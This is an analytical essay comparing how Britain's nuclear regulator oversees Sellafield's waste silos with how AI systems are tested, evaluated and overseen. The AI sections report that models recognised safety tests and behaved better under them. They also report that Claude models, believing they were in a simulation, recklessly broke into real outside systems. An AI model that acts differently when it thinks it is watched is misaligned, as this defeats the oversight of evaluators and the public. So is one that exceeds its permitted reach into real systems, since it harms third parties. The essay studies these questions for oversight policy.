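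The fire risk also led ONR's inspectors to disagree about how much oxygen to allow in the silo. Sellafield Ltd had asked for a higher limit because opening the silo would let in some air. ONR's formal procedure for such disputes put the permission on hold. A senior specialist reviewed the case and recommended granting the permission, but wanted the company to treat any level above 5% as abnormal and correct it urgently, and to show that its staff could cope with small, frequent leaks of argon. ONR agreed to the new limit in February 2020 and asked the company to report any reading above 5%.

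In the same review, the specialist asked whether ONR had assigned enough people to such an important assessment, and whether every decision that could have large effects beyond the site should include an analysis of possible faults. The dispute procedure worked, in that the permission was stopped until somebody had examined the disagreement. But the specialist's questions suggest that the original assessment might not have been thorough enough, and ONR might not have noticed if its inspectors had all agreed.

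Finally, Sellafield Ltd decided to *start with one compartment* and to work on it in stages. Staff would first open the door and check the gas without touching the waste. Next they would move some waste around, then fill two boxes, then fill ten more and send all twelve to a store. They would begin continuous retrieval only after that. The company's own safety committees had to approve each stage, and ONR asked for a review of the oxygen limit after the twelfth box.

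The choice of compartment affects how much people learn. At the cladding silo, Sellafield Ltd chose compartment 5 because it offered the most to learn. At the swarf silo it began with compartment 10, which was a safer start because a layer of mixed waste about nine metres deep lies on top and hydrogen is an acute danger only when workers disturb the waste. But no other compartment has such a layer, and about 80% of the waste in the silo is swarf, so success there is weaker evidence about the rest of the job.

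### What twelve boxes can prove

Sellafield Ltd expects to fill about 2,200 boxes from the cladding silo. Suppose the first twelve caused no serious incident and all the boxes were alike. Even if each box had a 22% chance of causing a serious incident, there would be about a one in twenty chance of filling twelve without one (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Twelve boxes without a serious incident would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only incident rates above about 22%. In practice the boxes differ, which weakens the evidence further.

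Staff can therefore learn much more from the first twelve boxes by taking measurements every time than by counting accidents. They can record how the oxygen level changes when the door opens, how much dust the grab raises and whether the seals hold. If oxygen stays far below the limit for all twelve boxes, engineers learn something about the margin of safety even though there has been no fire.

The evidence also has to be kept. Staff planned to identify the waste partly from video of the retrieval, but in 2022 an ONR inspector found that the system automatically recorded over the footage after 30 days. The company had to arrange to keep the useful parts before it could start retrieving the waste. Otherwise, it would have taken on the extra risk of opening the silo while losing some of the knowledge that helped to justify that risk.

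Safety at both silos now depends heavily on staff following instructions, so ONR also collects evidence about the staff. In the year to March 2026 it inspected training, qualifications, operating instructions and the organisation's capability. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield site inspection ID 54045* (2026) rated all four green, but the companion report, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield site inspection ID 54046* (2026), rated organisational capability amber.

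### Does "fit for purpose" excuse low standards?

ONR calls methods like these "fit for purpose", which it defines as "legally compliant but appropriate to the particular risks which have to be controlled". A critic could reply that almost any method is appropriate by this definition if the building is in bad enough condition. The licensee proposes the shortcut and justifies it by the decay of its own building. The eight factors set no limit on how far a method can fall below good practice.

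McFadden answers that ONR has not lowered its standards by accepting a temporary rise in risk, because the licensee must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under ONR's guide, a licensee may cite an old facility's coming closure as a reason not to improve it only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Inspectors do not consider national interests such as "keeping the lights on" in their decisions, because ONR believes it has no lawful authority to weigh them.

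McFadden's answer is correct about the law but does not fully meet the objection. A duty to do what is practicable requires less where less is practicable, so protection can fall while the duty stays the same. For example, storing flammable waste untreated is a lower standard than treating it first. ONR would be more candid if it said that it sometimes accepts lower standards temporarily and explained what the public gets in return.

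One way to tell a sensible shortcut from an excuse is to check whether it removes the danger sooner. Each departure from good practice at the cladding silo brought forward the day when the old building would be empty of waste. A licensee that used the same argument to keep running a substandard plant, with no plan to remove the danger, would be asking for a lower standard without offering the public anything in return.

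### AI has the records but lacks the explanation

Sellafield's engineers understand how magnesium burns but don't know exactly how much of it is in each place. AI developers have the opposite problem. They have an exact copy of the model and can record every request and reply, but cannot explain in general how its billions of numbers produce a particular answer.

Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation by studying what happens inside a model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitoring, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. A regulator could accept their output as one piece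 of evidence, but could not treat their finding no problems as proof of safety, much as ONR would not accept argon as the only protection against fire.

The remaining option is testing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

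Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised their safety tests as tests. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its ordinary test results had therefore made it look a little safer than it was. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed this example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

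The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulation, can be worse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

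In both examples, the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it took the situation to be real. Magnesium, by contrast, burns the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI test may measure only how a model behaves when it takes the situation to be a test, so evidence from ordinary use is worth more than the same amount of evidence from tests. Suppliers of a widely used system can gather plenty of this evidence if they keep records of its use and somebody checks them for harm.

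The evidence also goes out of date. The contents of a silo change slowly, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and a customer can connect it to a new database or let it act without approval. A hospital that has used one version safely for two years has only indirect evidence about the next one.

### Learning in small steps

AI suppliers already release some products to a small group first. They would have to choose the size of each stage of release carefully to learn as much as Sellafield Ltd hoped to learn from one compartment.

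Suppose a hospital group tries a new model on 1,000 cases and finds no serious failures. A standard rule of thumb is that the true failure rate is then below three divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence, so it could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the next stage could produce about 30 serious failures if it covers 10,000 cases, or about six if it covers 2,000.

The same figures apply at every later stage. After 100,000 clean cases, a tenfold increase could again produce about 30 failures, because the possible failure rate falls in proportion to the growth of the trial. Going from 1,000 cases to a million takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings. A cautious supplier that doubles each time takes more than three times as many steps, but each step exposes patients to a fifth as many possible failures.

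This calculation assumes that nobody notices a failure until the stage is over. If staff spot failures at once, they can stop after the first, and bigger stages become safer. But a missed cancer may take a year to be discovered, so a supplier that expands every month would learn very little about such harm. The waiting time between stages should depend on how long the harm takes to appear.

The trial would also need a fixed version of the model, because if the supplier changes it during the trial, the earlier cases count for less. The hospitals would have to keep enough records to investigate a failure, which conflicts with deleting patients' data quickly. They could partly resolve this by removing names and keeping only a sample of routine cases. They should also include difficult patients early on, as Sellafield Ltd did when it chose the compartment it could learn the most from, because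 success on easy scans is weak evidence that the model can handle hard ones.

Like the silo's 5% oxygen level, the threshold for stopping should be set before the trial begins. A supplier that chooses the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above them.

Once society depends on an AI system, it is too late to introduce it in small steps that could reveal its faults with little harm. Its supplier can still gradually introduce changes, such as a new version or a new power to act without human approval.

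### When should missing evidence count against the operator?

Sellafield Ltd could not have surveyed the bottom of the cladding silo without the dangerous work of opening it, but it could easily have recorded the information it already had about its critical equipment. It makes sense to hold an operator responsible for a gap in the evidence only if it could have filled the gap at a reasonable cost and without creating a worse danger. British law already tends towards this approach, since a licensee has to show why it could not do more.

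An AI supplier will usually find it harder than a nuclear operator to excuse gaps in its safety evidence, because it can test a copy of its model on thousands of old cases without endangering anyone. If a good result would be easy to obtain and would help the company, a regulator can reasonably ask why the company hasn't produced one. There may be an innocent reason, such as a customer's refusal to share confidential records. But no supplier can yet fully explain how its model works, and a regulator that counted this against them would in effect be banning the technology.

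What the regulator should do in the meantime depends on how much harm the system might be causing. In the invented hospitals from earlier, working without the AI system causes four serious injuries a week, and a substitute is 26 weeks away. This time nobody knows whether the system's fault causes one injury a week or ten. Both are equally likely, and two weeks of tests would show which is right.

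| Choice | Injuries if the fault causes 1 a week | Injuries if the fault causes 10 a week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for all 26 weeks | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Keep running for all 26 weeks | 26 | 260 | 143 |
| Keep running during the tests, then choose | 26 | 116 | 71 |
| Pause during the tests, then choose | 32 | 104 | 68 |

Without the tests, the regulator should stop the system, even though there is a 50% chance that it prevents three injuries a week. Testing lets the hospitals avoid more than 30 injuries on average. Pausing the system during the tests is slightly better than running it, if the hospitals can restart it without trouble. A supplier that believes in its product has a strong reason to cooperate, because if it refused, the regulator's best choice would be to stop the system.

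The answer changes if the worst plausible fault causes five injuries a week instead of ten. The average for leaving the system running then falls to 78, below the figure for switching it off, so missing evidence alone would not justify switching it off. Testing would still be worthwhile, but the regulator could not credibly threaten to switch the system off if the supplier refused.

Neither version of the calculation supports letting the supplier expand. Hospitals that have never used the system still have their own staff and procedures, so waiting two weeks would do them little harm. A regulator could let existing hospitals keep using the system during the tests while refusing to let new ones join.

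## How closely should a regulator work with an operator it cannot replace?

A regulator gets most of its evidence about a hazard from the people who manage it, so it needs them to talk openly, and they are more likely to do so with an inspector they trust. But an inspector who has spent years earning that trust may find it hard to refuse their requests.

ONR has worked closely with Sellafield Ltd since 2014. It had no other operator to work with. Even when the NDA ended the private contractors' role in 2016, Sellafield Ltd remained the licensee.

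### Why ONR moved closer

ONR became a separate public body in April 2014, the year after Sellafield Ltd halted its plans for emptying the cladding silo. In its plan for 2014–15, ONR set aside £5 million of a £62.7 million budget for Sellafield. It also promised a strategy to deal with many years of "slower than ideal progress" (Dalton, 2014, *UK Regulator Allocates Budget For 'National Priority' Of Sellafield*).

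In *A guide to enabling regulation* (2020), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted part of the blame, admitting that both it and the site had become too bureaucratic and, at times, too averse to risk. Projects slowed down because people thought ONR wanted "gold plating" in equipment and safety cases. Every organisation involved called hazard reduction its first priority, but they did not always act on it. McFadden adds that ONR had regulated each building in isolation, so each new issue it raised could draw people away from the worst hazards.

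High engineering standards also caused delay. In *Collaborative Working Is Driving Progress in Hazard and Risk Reduction Delivery*, Winspear Roberts, Jonsson and Hallington (2016) describe equipment that took longer to build and proved too complicated to operate. They ask why a machine needed for a few years should meet standards meant for decades of use, and whether cutting a low risk by a few per cent is worth the extra design time.

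The invented silo from earlier shows why waiting for a better design may not be safer. Controlled retrieval there carried a total accident risk of 0.5%. If two more years of design work cut that risk by 3%, it would fall by 0.015 percentage points. But leaving the waste in the old building for those two years would add 0.021 points, so waiting for the better machine would leave people slightly less safe.

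### Eight themes and six organisations

ONR built its new strategy around eight themes, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation kept for 2020–25.

| Theme | What ONR wanted |
|---|---|
| Common priorities | Everyone works first on the projects that reduce the hazard most |
| Effective use of resources | Staff and money follow those priorities |
| Blockers and bureaucracy | Organisations drop procedures that add delay without adding safety |
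| Distractions and diversions | ONR's own demands do not pull people away from the worst buildings |
| Incentives and disincentives | Contracts and rewards encourage hazard reduction |
| Fit-for-purpose solutions | Engineers choose adequate methods that work sooner |
| Balance of risk | Everyone accepts a controlled rise in risk now for a lasting fall later |
| Communications | Organisations coordinate what they tell each other and the public |

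To put this into practice, ONR invited senior people from five other organisations to discuss what was holding up progress. These were Sellafield Ltd, the NDA, the Environment Agency, the energy department and the government body that oversees state-owned companies, now called UK Government Investments. The group became known as the *G6*.

Membership of the G6 was voluntary. Senior staff met every three months, and a working group called the Engine Room met monthly. ONR led the meetings at first, but the G6 had no formal chair because each member had legal duties that it could not hand to a committee.

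The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this way of working *enabling regulation*. Inspectors agree priorities with the licensee early, explain exactly what the law requires and concentrate on results more than procedure. ONR says this suits licensees that broadly comply with the law, and that inspectors have less room for it as breaches become more serious. The swarf silo was a difficult case for this approach, because ONR found Sellafield Ltd in breach over the leak while working with it to empty the building.

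One early success was at the site's oldest fuel pond. Its fuel had to pass through an ageing plant where the equipment kept causing delays. The National Nuclear Laboratory ran the plant and also needed it for naval and power station work. The laboratory shared commercially sensitive plans with ONR and Sellafield Ltd and rescheduled some shutdowns, while ONR accepted simpler repairs. Winspear Roberts and colleagues report that the last of this fuel left in September 2015, cutting the risk from the pond by more than half.

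Another of their examples is harder to judge. ONR limited how much highly radioactive liquid Sellafield could hold from reprocessing. In 2014 one of the three vitrification lines was out of action for a long time, and the company risked exceeding the limit. It could have stopped reprocessing, but that would have halted some of its hazard reduction work. ONR agreed to a different set of controls instead.

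A regulator that changes a limit just as the company is about to break it invites suspicion. ONR had a reasonable case for the change, because stocks had fallen by more than 60% since 2000 and the backlog that had led to the limit was gone. But Winspear Roberts and colleagues expected most of the liquid to be gone in under ten years. That was optimistic, since by 2024 Sellafield Ltd was planning to run the glass-making plant until 2039.

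### Did it work?

Workers first removed waste from the swarf silo in April 2022 and from the cladding silo in December 2023, after decades in which nobody had managed to. ONR had changed its approach eight years before the first removal. That is a long time to wait for an effect, but the machinery took years to build.

Much of the praise for the G6 came before then. An international review meeting on nuclear waste called ONR's approach good practice in 2015, when both silos were still full. Winspear Roberts worked for ONR, Jonsson for the NDA and Hallington for Sellafield Ltd, so each had a reason to present the partnership as a success.

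Some of the progress also had other causes. McFadden acknowledges that Sellafield Ltd had made some of the main decisions about how to enter the cladding silo before ONR changed its approach. The research that cut the treatment of swarf silo waste from 22 stages to three began around 2012, although the G6 helped to put it into practice. In 2016, the NDA took direct control of Sellafield Ltd, replacing a contracting model that the National Audit Office says had been unsuitable for such uncertain work. Nobody can separate these causes, because there is no way to observe what would have happened at Sellafield if ONR had kept its old approach.

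As a rough comparison, the site made good progress outside the G6's main field of work. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the G6 was aimed specifically at the legacy plants, yet the National Audit Office found better progress with plutonium. Since 2019 Sellafield Ltd had repackaged 916 corroding containers and emptied one of its older stores, and ONR had closed two of its three most serious concerns about plutonium storage. This does not show that the G6 failed, because repackaging containers is easier than emptying a silo of unknown waste.

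The G6 probably helped more with starting retrieval than with keeping it on schedule. Six organisations can remove an obstacle by agreeing on a priority or a simpler method. But the company later missed most of its retrieval targets because of problems like crane repair and maintenance training, which agreement alone could not solve.

By 2023 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) was worried enough about Sellafield Ltd to put pressure on its owner, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA). *Minutes of the ONR Board* (2023) record that ONR had written to ask Sellafield Ltd for clear plans to improve, and would write separately to the NDA seeking its "robust engagement". ONR also planned to invite the NDA's chief executive to a meeting of ONR's security committee that September. In its June letter to the NDA, ONR said the NDA should do more to support Sellafield Ltd and hold it to account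 for delivery, safety and security, partly because the NDA had legal duties of its own.

By then the NDA had been in the G6 with ONR for nine years. In 2018 a House of Commons committee had already found that neither the NDA nor its department was holding Sellafield to account effectively. Sharing a goal had not made it clear who was responsible when the company fell short.

The £2.1 million bonus overpayment that year, about £200 for each employee, showed the same weakness. The company's own non-executive directors and the NDA had objected to the calculation, but the company paid before resolving their objections. The Treasury later agreed that staff could keep the money. The National Audit Office traces the dispute to an older disagreement about how much freedom a licensee needs from its owner to meet its legal duties, including whether it should control pay. Incentives had been one of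 ONR's eight themes since 2014, but the owner still could not stop a payment it thought was wrong.

### Can a regulator share a goal and stay independent?

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery if inspectors come to see problems as the company does.

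ONR has some protection against this. Finnerty told the Lords committee that inspectors who join from a licensee do not regulate it for several years, and that independence in decisions is a "red line". ONR answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no nuclear projects to promote. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022* concluded that this arrangement was working well.

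These rules deal with former employers and ministers, but do less about a goal that the regulator shares with the company. ONR made hazard reduction at Sellafield its own first priority, so a refusal that delays retrieval is also a setback for ONR. At the 2015 Sellafield Excellence Awards, senior staff from the G6 organisations judged the company's projects and picked two winning teams. It is awkward for a regulator to help give a prize to a team it may later have to take action against.

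A naval case in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide raises a similar concern. The warship HMS Albion had to leave a dry dock at Devonport on time. This required mobile cranes near a dock holding the nuclear submarine HMS Vanguard, and the existing safety case did not cover accidents with those cranes. ONR took Albion's strategic importance into account, reused evidence from earlier inspections to shorten its assessment, and gave permission. It says it maintained nuclear safety. ONR also says its inspectors leave national interests out of their safety decisions. Considering Albion's importance is consistent with that if urgency affected only how fast ONR worked, but an outsider would need to see ONR's reasoning to be sure.

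Defenders of the G6 reply that keeping a distance had already failed. While inspectors judged each proposal separately and cautiously, the waste stayed where it was. A regulator's independence does little for the people living nearby if the silo keeps decaying. This argument is strong, though it comes mainly from ONR. The private contracting model was also failing in those years, so the regulator's distance may not have been the only cause of the delay.

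ONR has also continued to enforce the law. It prosecuted the company over cyber security in 2024. It later sent another enforcement letter after four inspections between January 2023 and January 2026 found shortfalls in maintenance and testing at the site's nuclear materials facilities (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2026). The letter is some evidence that the company has not captured ONR, although a stricter regulator might have acted before a fourth inspection found shortfalls.

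The theory behind this mixture of cooperation and punishment is called *responsive regulation*. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator begin with persuasion, move up to warnings and penalties if the company does not cooperate, and return to persuasion once it does. They picture these responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base and loss of the company's licence at the tip. Regulators should rarely have to take away a licence, because the threat of losing it leads companies to cooperate earlier.

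Suppose a company saves £2 million by putting off a safety job. The regulator finds out and imposes two years of extra inspections, which cost the company £1.5 million a year. The company has lost £1 million overall, so it should cooperate next time. The threat is weaker at Sellafield because public money pays for the extra inspections and both sides know that nobody can close the silos. ONR is using the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid without a credible threat of the severest sanctions at the top.

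Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that the conditions for cooperation, in which the same people meet year after year and the regulator has wide discretion, help capture to develop. They proposed bringing in a third party, such as a public interest group, with access to the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take the company to court. None of the G6's six members is a trade union, residents' group or independent critic. Five are part of the state, and the sixth, Sellafield Ltd, is now owned by it.

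### The argument spreads beyond Sellafield

John Fingleton led a taskforce for the prime minister on nuclear regulation in Britain, both civil and military. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), concluded that regulation had played a central part in making Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The review describes a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success", so officials protect themselves by following procedure. ONR had described its own earlier behaviour at Sellafield in much the same way.

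The proposed remedy goes further than the G6, whose members try to agree and then each make their own decisions. Fingleton proposes a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would have the final say on all major nuclear regulatory decisions after hearing from regulators, industry and others. Until it exists, one regulator, normally ONR, would take the lead on each project. Hearings would be public unless national security prevented it, giving outsiders a better chance to follow the argument than they have with private meetings.

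Fingleton also wants the government, instead of individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. An elected government has a good claim to make that choice, but at Sellafield it also owns the operator and pays for the clean-up, so it could reduce its own bill by declaring more risk tolerable. The review says its proposals are not intended to weaken safety and expects simpler rules to improve it. But it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It also did not directly cite the evidence people had submitted, partly so that they could speak openly, which means readers cannot check how often regulators demanded too much.

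A few months earlier, Finnerty had told the Lords committee that both ONR and the industry should be less averse to risk in some areas. The chair, Baroness Taylor, asked whether he understood why the public might not like that. Finnerty said he did, and that ONR had to explain that it would still insist on proper controls where the risks were significant. The 2022 government review had found that ONR was doing its job effectively and proposed no change to its form or functions, so the case for a complete redesign is less settled than Fingleton suggests, although parts of the nuclear industry may well be too cautious.

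### When the company decides what the inspector may see

ONR can inspect Sellafield without the company's consent, but most outside examination of advanced AI still depends on the developer's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from leading companies under voluntary agreements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also relies on companies to grant it access. It has said it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models.

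METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. An outsider without that data would have struggled to make the estimate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

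Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it speeds up its research could help its rivals. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment of how strong the evidence is, and Anthropic, the company being examined, decided what to remove.

| | ONR at Sellafield | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | The law | Anthropic |
| Who can end it? | Parliament, by changing the law | Anthropic |
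| Who decides what the public sees? | ONR, within legal limits | Anthropic, for its confidential evidence |
| Can the examiner block the next step? | Yes, where its permission is needed | No |

Outside evaluators also rely on what employees tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job.

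These two accounts do not show who is right. A company has to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with a good motive. The researchers said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, other employees may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI set the policies and decided on the dismissals, so outsiders would find it hard to trust even a fair decision.

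### When closeness is defensible

A regulator that works closely with a company must keep the power to refuse, and should have something to offer between approval and refusal. ONR did this after engineers found a crack in part of a boiler at Heysham 1 power station. The operator wanted to return three unaffected reactors at Heysham and Hartlepool to full power, and relied on a computer model of boiler temperatures to justify it. ONR would not allow that until measurements had confirmed the model, but it helped the operator develop a case for running at an intermediate power level, so the reactors could keep supplying electricity in the meantime. The measurements arrived late and eventually supported the operator.

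The inspectors who build the relationship should not decide alone whether to grant permission. ONR separates its Sellafield work into a collaborative strand and an enforcement strand, but in 2016 both came under the same deputy chief inspector. A second official who does not attend the joint meetings could review the most important decisions. The review would take some time, but it would make it harder for a friendly working group to approve its own plan.

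Published reasons matter most when the regulator has relaxed a requirement. It should state what the company asked for, what the regulator's own specialists disagreed about and what would reverse the decision. Some evidence about AI will have to stay secret, so a government institute could read the full report and decide which parts are too dangerous to publish. The evaluator should be free to say whether the withheld evidence makes its conclusion more or less worrying. Anthropic could then protect a research method without controlling what the public learns about the risk.

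Staff need to be able to speak to the examiner without asking their managers first. Finnerty said that ONR's inspectors talk to safety representatives, unions and leaders at Sellafield. Formal access does not always make people feel safe to speak, though. City AM's *Sellafield* reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was not convinced the site's culture was adequate, and that Sellafield Ltd had signed 16 non-disclosure agreements. These agreements cannot lawfully stop workers from reporting a danger to ONR, but workers who have signed them may not know that. An AI company that invites an evaluator in could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss, and let someone outside the company judge any alleged breach.

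Industry can fund oversight if the company being overseen cannot choose who receives the money. ONR recovers 98% of its costs from the nuclear industry, according to Process Engineering's *Nuclear power*, but Sellafield Ltd cannot respond to a critical report by hiring a more lenient regulator. Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator £1 million a year and both expect the contract to last another five years. If publishing a critical report creates a 30% chance of losing the contract, the evaluator's expected loss is £1.5 million. A compulsory levy on AI companies, distributed by a public body, would remove that penalty. Donations also avoid it, but donors can have their own opinions and may stop giving.

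An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still lose its access, and the fear of losing it may soften a report just as a fee would. A legal right of entry would help, as would letting several evaluators in, so that excluding one did not end the scrutiny. Without either, an evaluator can refuse only by withholding its name from a report. It should tell the company before the work starts which restrictions would make it do so.

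## What can be required before society comes to depend on a system?

Regulators, like evaluators, get better terms by setting them before the work starts. Refusing a plant that nobody uses yet does the public little harm. At that stage, British law now imposes requirements that the builders of the Sellafield silos never had to meet.

### What a new nuclear plant must promise first

The designers of a new nuclear plant have to show how it will be dismantled. They leave room for lifting equipment, choose surfaces that are easy to clean, and avoid metals such as cobalt that become strongly radioactive inside a reactor. This is meant to prevent another "locked vault" like the cladding silo. There is little evidence that it works, because Britain has yet to dismantle a large power station built to modern expectations. Sizewell B, the newest in operation, started up in 1995. The £2.9 billion cost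 of the machines, packaging plant and store for the swarf silo gives some idea of how expensive it is to add a way of removing waste later, although a well-designed silo would also have needed somewhere to send its waste.

Condition 35 of the site licence requires the licensee to have arrangements for *decommissioning*, which means closing a plant, cleaning it out and dismantling it. ONR can direct the licensee to begin. The condition makes the licensee responsible for decommissioning from the start of a plant's life, but it can't ensure that the plan is realistic. Sellafield Ltd holds its licence under the same condition, and its decommissioning dates have slipped by decades.

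The third duty is to set aside money for the clean-up. Under the Energy Act 2008, a company that wants to run a new nuclear power station needs ministers' approval for a funded decommissioning programme before it uses the site. It pays into an independent fund while the station is earning, and the Act protects that money from the company's other creditors. At Sellafield, by contrast, the clean-up competes for public money every year.

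Setting money aside early works only if the cost estimate is roughly right or somebody has to top up the fund. An older fund, the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, exists to pay for dismantling the power stations that EDF now runs, but the estimated cost rose, and taxpayers had to add £10.7 billion in about two years.

Finally, Condition 15 requires the licensee to review its safety cases periodically, normally with a full review every ten years. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) tells inspectors to expect the licensee to compare the plant with today's standards and check for ageing, missing spare parts and lost expertise. The review should look ahead at least ten years and, in less detail, to the end of the plant's life. The licensee should then judge whether the plant is fit to run until the next review and set a timetable for improvements. If it still hasn't carried out a recommendation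 from an earlier review, it needs a very strong argument for the delay.

These reviews deal with slow decline that nobody notices day to day, but they don't provide a replacement. Sellafield's old laboratory is subject to the same licence condition and still has no full replacement.

Ten years between safety reviews would be far too long for AI, where a model may last only a few months. The better precedent is ONR's requirement for a separate assessment when a licensee modifies a plant. A supplier that changes its model, or lets it act without human approval, should have to review its safety evidence at that point, even if no scheduled review is due.

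### How a bank can fail on Friday and open on Monday

Governments learned in the 2008 financial crisis that they could not let a large bank collapse, because people would lose access to their money. Large banks now need two plans. The bank sets out how it would rescue itself in a *recovery plan*, for example by selling a division. A *resolution plan* covers what the authorities would do if that failed. In Britain, the Bank of England writes the resolution plan.

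Resolution keeps a service going while the company that runs it fails or changes hands. When a bank fails, the resolution authority takes control, usually over a weekend, and makes shareholders and some lenders bear the losses while accounts and payments keep running. The authority then sells the bank, or moves its essential parts to a buyer or a temporary company. To prepare for this, the bank needs contracts that don't lapse when it fails, records that a buyer can use, and enough debt for the authority to write off or turn into shares.

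The American parent of Silicon Valley Bank UK failed on a Friday in March 2023, and the Bank of England at first intended to put the British company into insolvency. Over the weekend it instead used its resolution powers to sell the company to HSBC for £1, and customers could use their accounts on Monday. The legal powers and a willing buyer mattered more than the original plan to let the company fail.

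Credit Suisse, a far larger bank, got into trouble the same month. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but instead arranged an emergency takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. Resolution has therefore worked for a small bank but remains largely unproven for the biggest ones.

Sellafield went through something similar in 2016, when the NDA removed the private contractors but left the licensee and its staff in place. An AI supplier could also fail or lose the right to operate while hospitals still needed its model. An administrator could keep the model running if it had access to the weights, the software to run them, enough computing capacity and a few engineers. The supplier would have to arrange all this in advance, perhaps by depositing a copy of the weights with a trusted third party, although that copy could also be stolen.

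Resolution helps only when the operator is at fault. If the model itself is dangerous, a new owner would run the same dangerous model, and the model's users would need a substitute.

### The suppliers behind the banks

Banks also depend on technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. For any service that supports a critical function, a firm also needs a tested exit plan and a contract that obliges the supplier to continue the service during a transition. The first annual figures under DORA attribute a third of IT failures to third parties, which suggests why such requirements are needed (Walker, 2026).

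EU regulators use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. They look at how important a supplier is to the financial system, which critical functions it supports and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then give the supplier a chance to object.

In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as a mix of cloud, data centre, network and financial technology providers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg among them.

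Britain's financial regulators began overseeing their first four critical suppliers on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that they have to test how they would cope with severe disruption, report incidents and assess themselves, and that regulators can order an expert review. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

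Both schemes have limits. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries. Oversight also doesn't create alternative suppliers. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes pressure on clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to use more cloud suppliers.

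Neither list yet includes a company that specialises in AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell them. In January 2026 a committee of MPs said the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. On 2 December, EU regulators signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

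Regulators designate a supplier only once many firms depend on it, so designation comes late. Parliament created the British powers in 2023, but a major cloud outage disrupted many financial firms in October 2025, nine months before the first designations took effect. The exit plan is the more useful model for AI, because a customer can write one when it signs its first contract, while it still has other ways of doing the work.

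### The EU's exemption for systems already in use

The EU's AI Act places extensive duties on *high-risk* systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

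One reason was a shortage of technical standards explaining how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

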